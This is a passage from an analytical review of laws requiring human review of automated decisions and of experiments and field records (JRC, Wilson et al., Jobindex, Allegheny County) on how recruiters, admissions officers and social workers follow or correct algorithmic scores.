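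Colorado's definition of the reviewer is the most detailed of the four in this table, and it does a different job from the others:

| Law | What the human must do | What follows if she does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Have authority and competence to change the decision, and consider the relevant data | The article doesn't apply |
| UK, Article 22A | Have real influence before the decision takes effect, with authority, discretion and competence | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
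| California's privacy rules | Understand the output, weigh it with other information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Have training and authority, consider primary evidence, understand the main factors and limits, and not default to the output | The firm has met its duty to review a decision after a complaint |

In the first three, a firm gains by claiming that a human was involved, so it has a reason to exaggerate the human's role. Colorado's law reduces that incentive by requiring the firm to offer the applicant human review.

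The statute also requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and how to carry out human review where it applies. It voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the cost of liability by contract, which this provision would limit in Colorado. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, so a rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing explanation. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the statute's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

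### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

All these laws assume that a suitable person with enough information and authority can correct a machine. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

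Green thinks each approach fails. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Giving officials discretion doesn't ensure that they override the algorithm in the right cases, and experiments suggest that they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Requiring "meaningful" involvement deals with the crudest rubber-stamping, but the usual remedies, such as training and explanations, haven't reliably made people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Colorado's rule that a reviewer must not default to the output is open to the same criticism, because a legislature can require independent judgment without knowing how to get reviewers to exercise it.

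His second objection is that such policies can make matters worse. The promise of a human check reassures the public and helps an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official overseeing the algorithm, who had little power over its design.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with *institutional oversight*, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before it used the algorithm, instead of on an official afterwards.

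One possible reply to Green draws on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), in which Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one of several roles a human can have in a system. A human may also slow the system down, give reasons, show respect for the person affected or be answerable for the result. Even if a recruiter is bad at catching the tool's mistakes, an applicant may reasonably want to explain a career break to a person. Green could accept this and still object that most policies promise accuracy and fairness. The three lawyers partly agree with him, since they criticise policymakers who add a human without deciding what role that person should have.

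In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires an overseer with enough causal power, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The first two resemble the legal requirements of authority and competence, but the other two have no clear counterpart in the ICO's test. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly could have every power the ICO looks for but little desire to use it.

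Green's proposal also leaves some work for individual reviewers. Even a welfare algorithm that a public body approved after excellent tests would get some families' cases wrong, and those families would need someone who could correct the mistakes. Green's criticism is strongest against treating human oversight as the main reason to trust an algorithm, and weaker against a right of appeal.

His proposal is harder to apply to private hiring, because a firm has no electorate to approve its software. A regulator could adopt the first half of the proposal and require the firm to show, before it uses the tool, that recruiters working at the planned speed catch a reasonable share of the tool's mistakes. The firm could mix 50 wrongly scored CVs with ordinary ones and count how many of the errors its recruiters catch. Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Colorado's definition of meaningful human review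 expressly requires such a test.

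## Controlled experiments on people advised by AI

Ben Green's case against relying on human overseers depends largely on experiments, because no one can tell from a single decision what a reviewer would have done without the tool. An experimenter can give advice to some people, withhold it from others and compare their decisions. In the experiments on hiring, reviewers seldom filtered out a tool's bias, but they differed greatly in how closely they followed its advice.

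### What random assignment can show

Suppose a large employer lets 100 recruiters choose whether to see a tool's scores, and those who choose to see them invite fewer people with career breaks. The scores may have caused the difference, or recruiters who dislike career breaks may also like scores. If the employer instead decided by lot who saw the scores, the two groups of recruiters would be alike on average in every other respect, and

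effect of showing scores = average result with scores − average result without them.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) develops this method for cases in which a human makes the final decision, and applies it to risk scores used before trial. The method measures an average effect. In hiring, for example, it might show that scores led to 20 fewer interviews for people with career breaks, but it could not identify the 20 people who would otherwise have been invited.

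Most experimenters also invent the candidates. This lets them make two CVs equally good and vary only the applicant's apparent race, so any gap between the groups must come from race or from the advice. But a participant who chooses badly never has to work with the person she picked or face complaints from rejected applicants, and she doesn't have several months to learn which scores to distrust. It's hard to know how these differences affect the results. A recruiter with more to lose might read more carefully, or she might be more eager to have a score she could cite if the new employee turned out badly. A few researchers have tested advice inside real institutions, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) did in college admissions.

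### 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), designed to use real applicants and real payments. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and the average applicant got 61 right. Each also decided how much they would repay if somebody lent them 100 points that grew to 300, and the average choice was 108.

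The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would do well at the sums or repay the most. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They assigned the professionals at random to work alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI. Those with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from "− −" to "+ +". The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

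Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted that they would. They would have chosen better applicants by simply accepting the advice:

| | Sums completed by the person hired | Sums if the professional had always followed the AI | Points repaid by the borrower | Points if the professional had always followed the AI |
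|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals who worked alone picked applicants no better than chance, and giving them an AI didn't improve their choices.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, picking a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned the preference into a bias against women. The longer JRC report finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger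 among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they worked alone. The fair AI did not reduce the German professionals' bias against Italians.

Even advice that people rarely follow can reverse a small preference if it nearly always favors the same side. Suppose a professional working alone would choose the woman in 54 out of 100 mixed pairs. If the AI nearly always recommends the man, and she switches from the woman to the man in only six pairs, she chooses 48 women.

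These professionals had full authority to ignore the AI, and the screen showed its use of gender as a separate grade. If fairness had been one of the reasons guiding their decisions, they should have accepted less of the advice when it was discriminatory. Their acceptance rate didn't change, so their oversight failed the tracking condition with respect to fairness.

### Where the conclusions go beyond the figures

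The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The low rate of acceptance fits this conclusion, since following the advice would have paid better. But inattention could produce much the same figures, because somebody who clicked through the 12 pairs without much thought would also seem to reject half of the AI's advice. Among professionals without an AI, the applicants' characteristics and the professionals' own stated preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Low figures are common when people choose between similar options, but this one suggests that the choices were largely unpredictable even without an algorithm.

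The participants had little financial reason to concentrate. An HR professional earned four points for every sum her chosen applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30. Based on the averages in the table, always following the fair AI would have earned her about 22 cents more, and always following the generic AI about 84 cents more. But the researchers screened out hundreds of people who failed questions about the rules and removed anyone who finished in under five minutes, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

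Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. Before the professionals made their choices, the researchers asked them which characteristics they preferred and how much these mattered. Professionals who preferred men chose more men, but this preference had about the same influence whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

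Suppose a professional is choosing between a man and a woman, each with a 50% chance. An AI's recommendation adds five percentage points to an applicant's chance, and her preference for men adds four points to the man's chance and takes four from the woman's. She then follows the AI 59% of the time when it recommends the man and 51% of the time when it recommends the woman. Without an AI she would choose the man 54% of the time, so the AI has neither strengthened nor weakened her preference, even though she appears to be overriding it in order to discriminate. The JRC's figures fit this addition. They are good evidence that human prejudice persists when the advice is fair, but weaker evidence that people accept or reject advice *because* of their prejudices.

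The researchers used the same comparison to test the economist T. A. Khan's worry that accurate and unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might accept a worker up to two points worse in order to hire a man. If an AI rates the woman 7 and the man 6, he hires the man. Without the AI he has to guess, and he may sometimes overestimate the woman's lead enough to hire her. They found no sign of this effect, but the professionals used the advice so little that it could hardly have helped them discriminate more precisely. The worry therefore remains for tools that people trust.

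The JRC's own summaries give different impressions of the result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both statements are true, but a reader of the second could easily assume that overseers accepted nearly all of the AI's advice.

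The study gives good reason to doubt that human review will remove a tool's bias on its own. It can't show what the professionals would have done if their employer had rewarded equal treatment, because the researchers paid them only for sums and repayments, which the generic AI predicted better. Rejecting the generic AI's advice was a mistake for anyone trying to earn the most money, but it could have been good oversight if the goal was to avoid discrimination.

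The professionals' own accounts did little to show who had relied on the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than those who didn't. Professionals given the generic AI also rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI. An employer would learn more from records of its recruiters' decisions than from asking them how independent they are.

### Choosing CVs with racially biased advice

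In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and an AI. They recruited 528 US residents online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so an attentive participant had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

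ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers kept those that a separate group of 40 people had rated about equally good. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. All the candidates were men.

The participants first completed one task without advice and then three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The recommendations were balanced in one of these three tasks, moderately biased in another and extremely biased in the third, in random order. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates when matching CVs to job descriptions, then used either those rates or the same rates in favor of non-white candidates. For the extreme bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated share of tasks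 in which participants chose more white than non-white candidates. High-status jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
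| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were close to the AI's rates. When the bias was extreme, they resisted a little but still followed the advice in at least 85% of tasks. Random assignment and the size of the effect make it very likely that the advice caused the shift. The task without advice always came first, so practice might have affected comparisons with it. However, the balanced advice, which came in random order with the rest, produced similar choices.

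The result doesn't quite show automation bias, which requires a person to follow advice despite having information that it is wrong. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, and nothing in any single CV contradicted the AI, so participants could reasonably use a recommendation to break a tie. They could detect the AI's bias only by noticing which group its recommendations favoured, and they saw very few recommendations.

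Such close choices are common in hiring. A recruiter filling the last of ten interview slots from two applicants who scored 82 and 81 is in much the same position as these participants. She may be free to choose either, but if she accepts the tool's order in every close case, whoever configured the tool has more influence than she does over which groups get interviews. The legal requirement that a reviewer have authority to change the decision doesn't address this, because Wilson and colleagues' participants had that authority and rarely used it to restore the balance.

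Participants' resistance depended partly on the direction of the bias. Those who later called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points when extreme advice matched common stereotypes, for example by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, but by about 49 points when it went against them. Perhaps people recognise a familiar kind of discrimination and discount it, but miss one they don't expect. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

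The participants were also working quickly. They had 48 seconds for each CV, though that is more than the 29 seconds the recruiter with 1,000 applications had. In 345 of the 2,300 tasks they chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues dropped those tasks, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. So people in a hurry made obvious mistakes that the AI had not recommended, and the published figures come from their more attentive work.

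The JRC did not remove inattentive choices in this way, which may explain part of the gap between its 55% and the much higher rates here. It also used professionals, showed them detailed grades, and told them whether the AI was biased. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, nobody can tell from them which difference mattered, or conclude that European professionals are simply more independent than the American public.

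### Earlier experiments

Researchers had been finding problems with human review for several years before these studies, often with tools that now look crude. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also departed from the score in ways that raised the estimated risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

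In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen found that a risk score can change how people weigh risk as well as how accurately they predict it. In a simulated programme of government loans, participants who saw the scores became more cautious about lending. This complicates the tracking condition, because if a score makes officials care more about default and less about helping families repair their homes, the system may later respond very well to reasons it helped to create.

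Experiments on hiring in this period gave mixed results. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), participants read eight short biographies and tried to find the four belonging to a particular occupation. Better models helped them choose more accurately, but some models reduced the gender bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. Unlike the JRC's participants, these people had a task with a clear answer in the text, which may have made it easier to use the advice well.

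*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the last two of three experiments they ran in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or from a human expert.

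Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the effect in their third experiment, with civil servants. They suggest that a recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to this kind of bias. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomize exposure to the scandal, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants for other reasons.

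In 2024, Sele and Chugunova published an online experiment with 292 people, *Putting a human in the loop*. Participants made predictions and could take a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could monitor and adjust the recommendations, their preference for the algorithm rose by seven percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, which made the decisions less accurate overall.

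The experiment shows that people can want the power to correct a tool and then use it in the wrong cases. This supports Green's objection that the promise of human review can make a weak tool easier to accept, but a small experiment with an abstract task can't establish how often that happens in a firm or a public agency.

### How people can trust a tool too much and too little

Automation bias and algorithm aversion sound like opposite faults, but one reviewer can have both. Suppose a tool compares 100 pairs of applicants and correctly identifies the better one in 80. A reviewer who rejects its recommendation chooses the other applicant. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* is the share of right recommendations she accepts and *b* is the share of wrong ones she accepts, her rate of correct choices is

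*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

| Reviewer | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 90%, whether right or wrong | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Accepts 55%, whether right or wrong | 44 | 11 | 53 |
| Accepts 95% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones | 76 | 8 | 88 |

These reviewers are invented, but the third accepts advice at about the rate the JRC found. She rejects 36 good recommendations, which is aversion, and accepts 11 bad ones. If the applicants' files showed that those 11 were wrong, she also has automation bias. Telling her to trust the tool more would lead her to reject fewer good recommendations but accept more bad ones.

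A reviewer improves on the tool only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she introduces. In symbols,

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) > *p* × (1 − *a*).

When the tool is right 80% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as tools improve, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to find and more right recommendations to reject by mistake.

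The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but a firm might accept several slightly worse choices to prevent one case of unlawful discrimination. The reviewer would then need to recognise discrimination in particular, but the JRC's professionals did not accept less advice from the discriminatory AI, even after a warning.

The number of times a recruiter overrode the score is weak evidence of control on its own, though a court might also want to know it. In the table, the reviewer who accepts 90% of recommendations, whether or not they are correct, makes ten overrides, of which two are correct. The best reviewer makes 16 overrides, of which 12 are correct. The firm would have to know which recommendations were wrong to tell these reviewers apart.

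### Remedies that researchers have tested

One promising remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) reports two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff who use RisCanvi see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. In the experiments, participants saw an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

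A firm could apply this by hiding the scores until the recruiter has recorded her own view. It would also have to give her more time, because an opinion formed in 29 seconds may not be worth much. The firm couldn't use this method for applicants the tool had already rejected, unless it showed her some of their files.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a vendor that relies on satisfied recruiters may have little reason to sell them.

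The evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Wilson and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation or the difficulty of the task. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl found that explanations could change how often people followed an AI without helping them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. The JRC gave explanations to everyone who got AI advice, so its experiment can't show what difference the explanations made. It does show that people can see that gender lowered an applicant's grade without becoming more suspicious of the advice.

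Wilson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates, and those who noticed that the AI was biased relied on it less. This doesn't prove that pointing out bias would reduce reliance, because the people who noticed it may have been more careful or more opposed to discrimination from the start. In the JRC's experiment, which did point out the bias, professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

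Wilson and colleagues tested a common form of bias training, the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups, such as white or Black people, with ideas such as high or low status. Participants took the test before choosing candidates in half of the conditions and afterwards in the other half. Taking the test beforehand appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

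That figure should be read cautiously because the overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind it was. The pattern also concerned the order of the tasks and the status of the job, with no reported difference depending on what the AI had recommended. So the test may have made people choose less stereotypically in general without making them better at resisting biased advice. Their test scores did not predict their decisions either.

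In the JRC experiment, changing the tool had a clearer effect than warning its users. Leaving gender out of the model removed the bias against women that the generic AI had introduced, but also made the advice less accurate. For the firm with 1,000 applications, correcting the ten-point deduction for career breaks would probably help more applicants than asking a recruiter to compensate for it in every file.

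Language models raise a further difficulty because they can produce fluent arguments for a recommendation, whereas Wilson and colleagues' simulated AI only marked which candidates it recommended. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons seem authoritative and lead reviewers to look for confirmation of a score instead of judging the evidence themselves. In September 2026 it called for experiments comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. It also called for measuring how serious the remaining mistakes are and whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others. A well-written but false account of why someone scored 64 could mislead a recruiter who would have questioned the number alone, while a reference to the line the parser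 misread could help her find the mistake.

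## Field trials and records of systems in use

Most participants in these experiments made choices that had little effect on anyone's life. Evidence from working institutions avoids that problem but is usually harder to interpret. Few organisations will choose at random which cases benefit from a tool, so researchers often have to rely on records. These trials and records also differ widely in how much people defer to the tools. The typical bail judge in Kentucky rejected a lenient recommendation about two-thirds of the time, while staff at Polish job centres changed the computer's decision in fewer than one case in a hundred.

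### Two scores for one applicant

In the 2021–2022 admissions cycle, reviewers at a highly selective US university had more applications to read than before and fewer test scores to go on. The university gave them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, showing which tenth of the pool (or *decile*) the applicant fell into by predicted chance of admission. Reviewers could use it to decide what to read first and to flag strong applications they might otherwise overlook. Hansol Lee and three colleagues built two models to produce the score and chose at random which model's score the reviewers saw. They describe the results in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

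Both models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. They were about equally good at predicting admissions, but they gave different deciles to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and their scores differed by about 1.5 deciles on average. An applicant could be a 5 or an 8 depending on how many years of data the developers had used. This disagreement also made the trial ethically possible. It would be wrong to lower an applicant's score just to see the effect, but no applicant in this trial received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

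The researchers wanted to measure *algorithmic sensitivity*, the average change in a person's chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees the higher of two available scores instead of the lower:

algorithmic sensitivity = P(admitted | higher score shown) − P(admitted | lower score shown).

If reviewers admitted 40% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 30% when they saw the lower one, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. The university's reviewers came out far below that:

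| | Applicants | Admitted when reviewers saw the higher score | Admitted when they saw the lower score | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 points |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 points |

The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.33 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points and includes zero. The effect did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. The estimate was slightly negative among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, for whom a better score might be expected to matter most.

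The researchers say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so an effect too small for the trial to exclude could still be large relative to an applicant's chances. A rise from 4% to 5%, for example, would make someone a quarter more likely to get in. The trial does rule out the kind of deference that Wilson and colleagues found online, where participants' choices closely followed the advice.

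The university had no cut-off, so no score triggered a rejection at any stage. Reviewers also read essays, recommendation letters and other material, some of which the models never received. At the firm with a cut-off of 70, by contrast, if one model scored an applicant 64 and an equally accurate one scored him 76, the vendor's choice between them would determine whether anyone read his file.

The researchers offer two explanations for their result. Reviewers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously while ignoring differences of a decile or two. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show how the scores as a whole affected admissions, because reviewers saw a score for every applicant.

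Decisions can be independent of an arbitrary score and still be unfair. Both models learned from the university's own past decisions, so both would probably have copied any habit of undervaluing applicants from rural schools, and swapping one score for the other would not have revealed it. Independence does not show that the decisions were accurate either. A reviewer who ignored the score and admitted people by tossing a coin would have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero. Accuracy is also hard to check, since admissions officers weigh many aims and have no agreed right answer to compare their choices with. In terms of the tracking condition, the trial suggests that decisions did not respond much to one irrelevant fact (which of the two models the university used), but it does not show whether they responded to the relevant ones.

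### Whether people correct an unbalanced list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

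Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by *conditional demographic parity*, which holds when women and men in the same pool of qualified candidates are equally likely to be selected. They express it as a ratio:

P(selected | woman, qualified) / P(selected | man, qualified).

Suppose 4,000 women and 6,000 men are qualified, and recruiters contact 160 of the women and 300 of the men. The women's chance of being contacted is 4% and the men's is 5%, so the ratio is 0.8. Recruiters would have had to contact 200 women to reach parity. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though this rule has no particular standing in Denmark.

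| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The software alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found afterwards by searching | 0.876 |

In every row, women were less likely than men to be chosen. The software's choices were the least balanced, and those of recruiters who combined it with their own searches were the most balanced. The balance improved as recruiters paid more attention to each person. When they skipped the list, the ratio rose from 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.813 for the people they contacted.

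Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiter and software is more than the sum of its parts. This is less certain than the table suggests, because the recruiters decided when to consult the software's list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The software's results allow a rough check, since it produced a list for every job whether or not anyone looked at it. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. Jobindex did not retrain the model during the study, so this difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs or the candidates available at the time. The recruiters' own ratios differed by only 0.041 between the two groups of jobs, so much of the apparent benefit of combining human and machine may reflect which jobs the recruiters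 chose to check the list for.

The paper's text mistakenly gives the difference between the two groups as 0.063, which is the gap between the later searches (0.876) and the recruiters who skipped the list (0.813).

The evidence that recruiters improved the software's list is firmer, because it doesn't depend on comparing different jobs. On the jobs where recruiters checked the list, its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.791. It is unclear how they did this. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, so they can't simply have counted the women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have aimed for variety, perhaps without realising it. Another possibility is that the software learned recruiters' habits from the years when they could see names and photographs, and that someone reading a CV closely relies on those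 habits less.

Another weakness of the main ratios is that they count every available CV as qualified, so an electrician belongs to the pool for a nursing job. If Jobindex handled many vacancies in male-dominated trades, the ratio would fall even if recruiters treated every applicant equally. But when the researchers looked at 87 job categories separately, women were still under-represented among the people contacted in 74. The study stops at the first message to a candidate because Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

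A better-known case of people correcting a tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate, or "screen in". Since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported that the tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When screeners used the tool but made the decisions themselves, the gap was 9 points.

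The county then told the researchers that its own analysts used different data, with fewer errors in identifying individual children. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the new data:

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
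| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Screeners with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding held up, but the tool never made decisions alone. Its figures show what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, which would have meant investigating many more families. The additional investigations don't fully explain the difference in racial disparity between the tool and the screeners. The tool would have screened in Black children 36% more often than white children, while the screeners did so 16% more often.

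The last row of the table shows that the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, almost the same as the 7.1 points afterwards. So the screeners stopped the tool from widening the gap, but the screeners and the tool together hardly did better than the screeners had alone.

The new data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and the screeners. The tool had seemed 4.5 points more accurate, but it was now 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was better.

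### Noticing that a score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers study whether screeners could recognise wrong scores. For a time, the tool received some incorrect data, such as a zero where a family had a relevant history, and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory screen-in", although a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the others. After visiting, the county also opened a case much more often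 for families whose scores had been too low.

The screeners still had the caller's account and could look up the correct history themselves in the county's records. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and they wonder whether staff who start with the tool will do as well. The same question applies to recruitment, because a person who has only ever read the CVs that software ranked highest has had little practice in finding good candidates without it.

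A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have calculated with correct data. A family with a mistakenly high score was not necessarily safe, and many of those calls may have given good reasons to investigate, so the 57% is not an error rate. The fault was also not random, because families with long official histories had more information that could be lost. A screener could see that history in the county's records.

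*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence about what happens to children. It reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another US county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Consulting the score was optional, and the teams kept full authority over the decision. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

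Children in families with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the county investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. The teams did not investigate everyone with a high score, and Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were also judging how much good a visit would do, which the score doesn't predict. For example, one child may have a high score because of events five years ago, although the family is now getting help, while another with a moderate score may have just moved in with a violent relative.

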